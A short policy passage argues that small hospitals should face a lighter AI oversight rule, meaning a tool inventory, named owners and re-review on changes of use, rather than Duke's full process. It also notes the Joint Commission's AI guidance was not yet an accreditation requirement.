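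Making Duke's whole process compulsory would be a mistake, because a 60-bed hospital would probably produce paperwork without real oversight. A more realistic requirement would be an inventory of every AI tool, a named owner for each, and a new review when the users or the purpose change. As of December 2025, the Joint Commission had not added its AI guidance to its accreditation requirements, which hospitals must meet to bill insurers. If it added those three items, a small hospital could comply with a spreadsheet and a few hours of work a month. The hospital would then at least know which tools it has and whom to contact if doctors start using a list made for bed managers.
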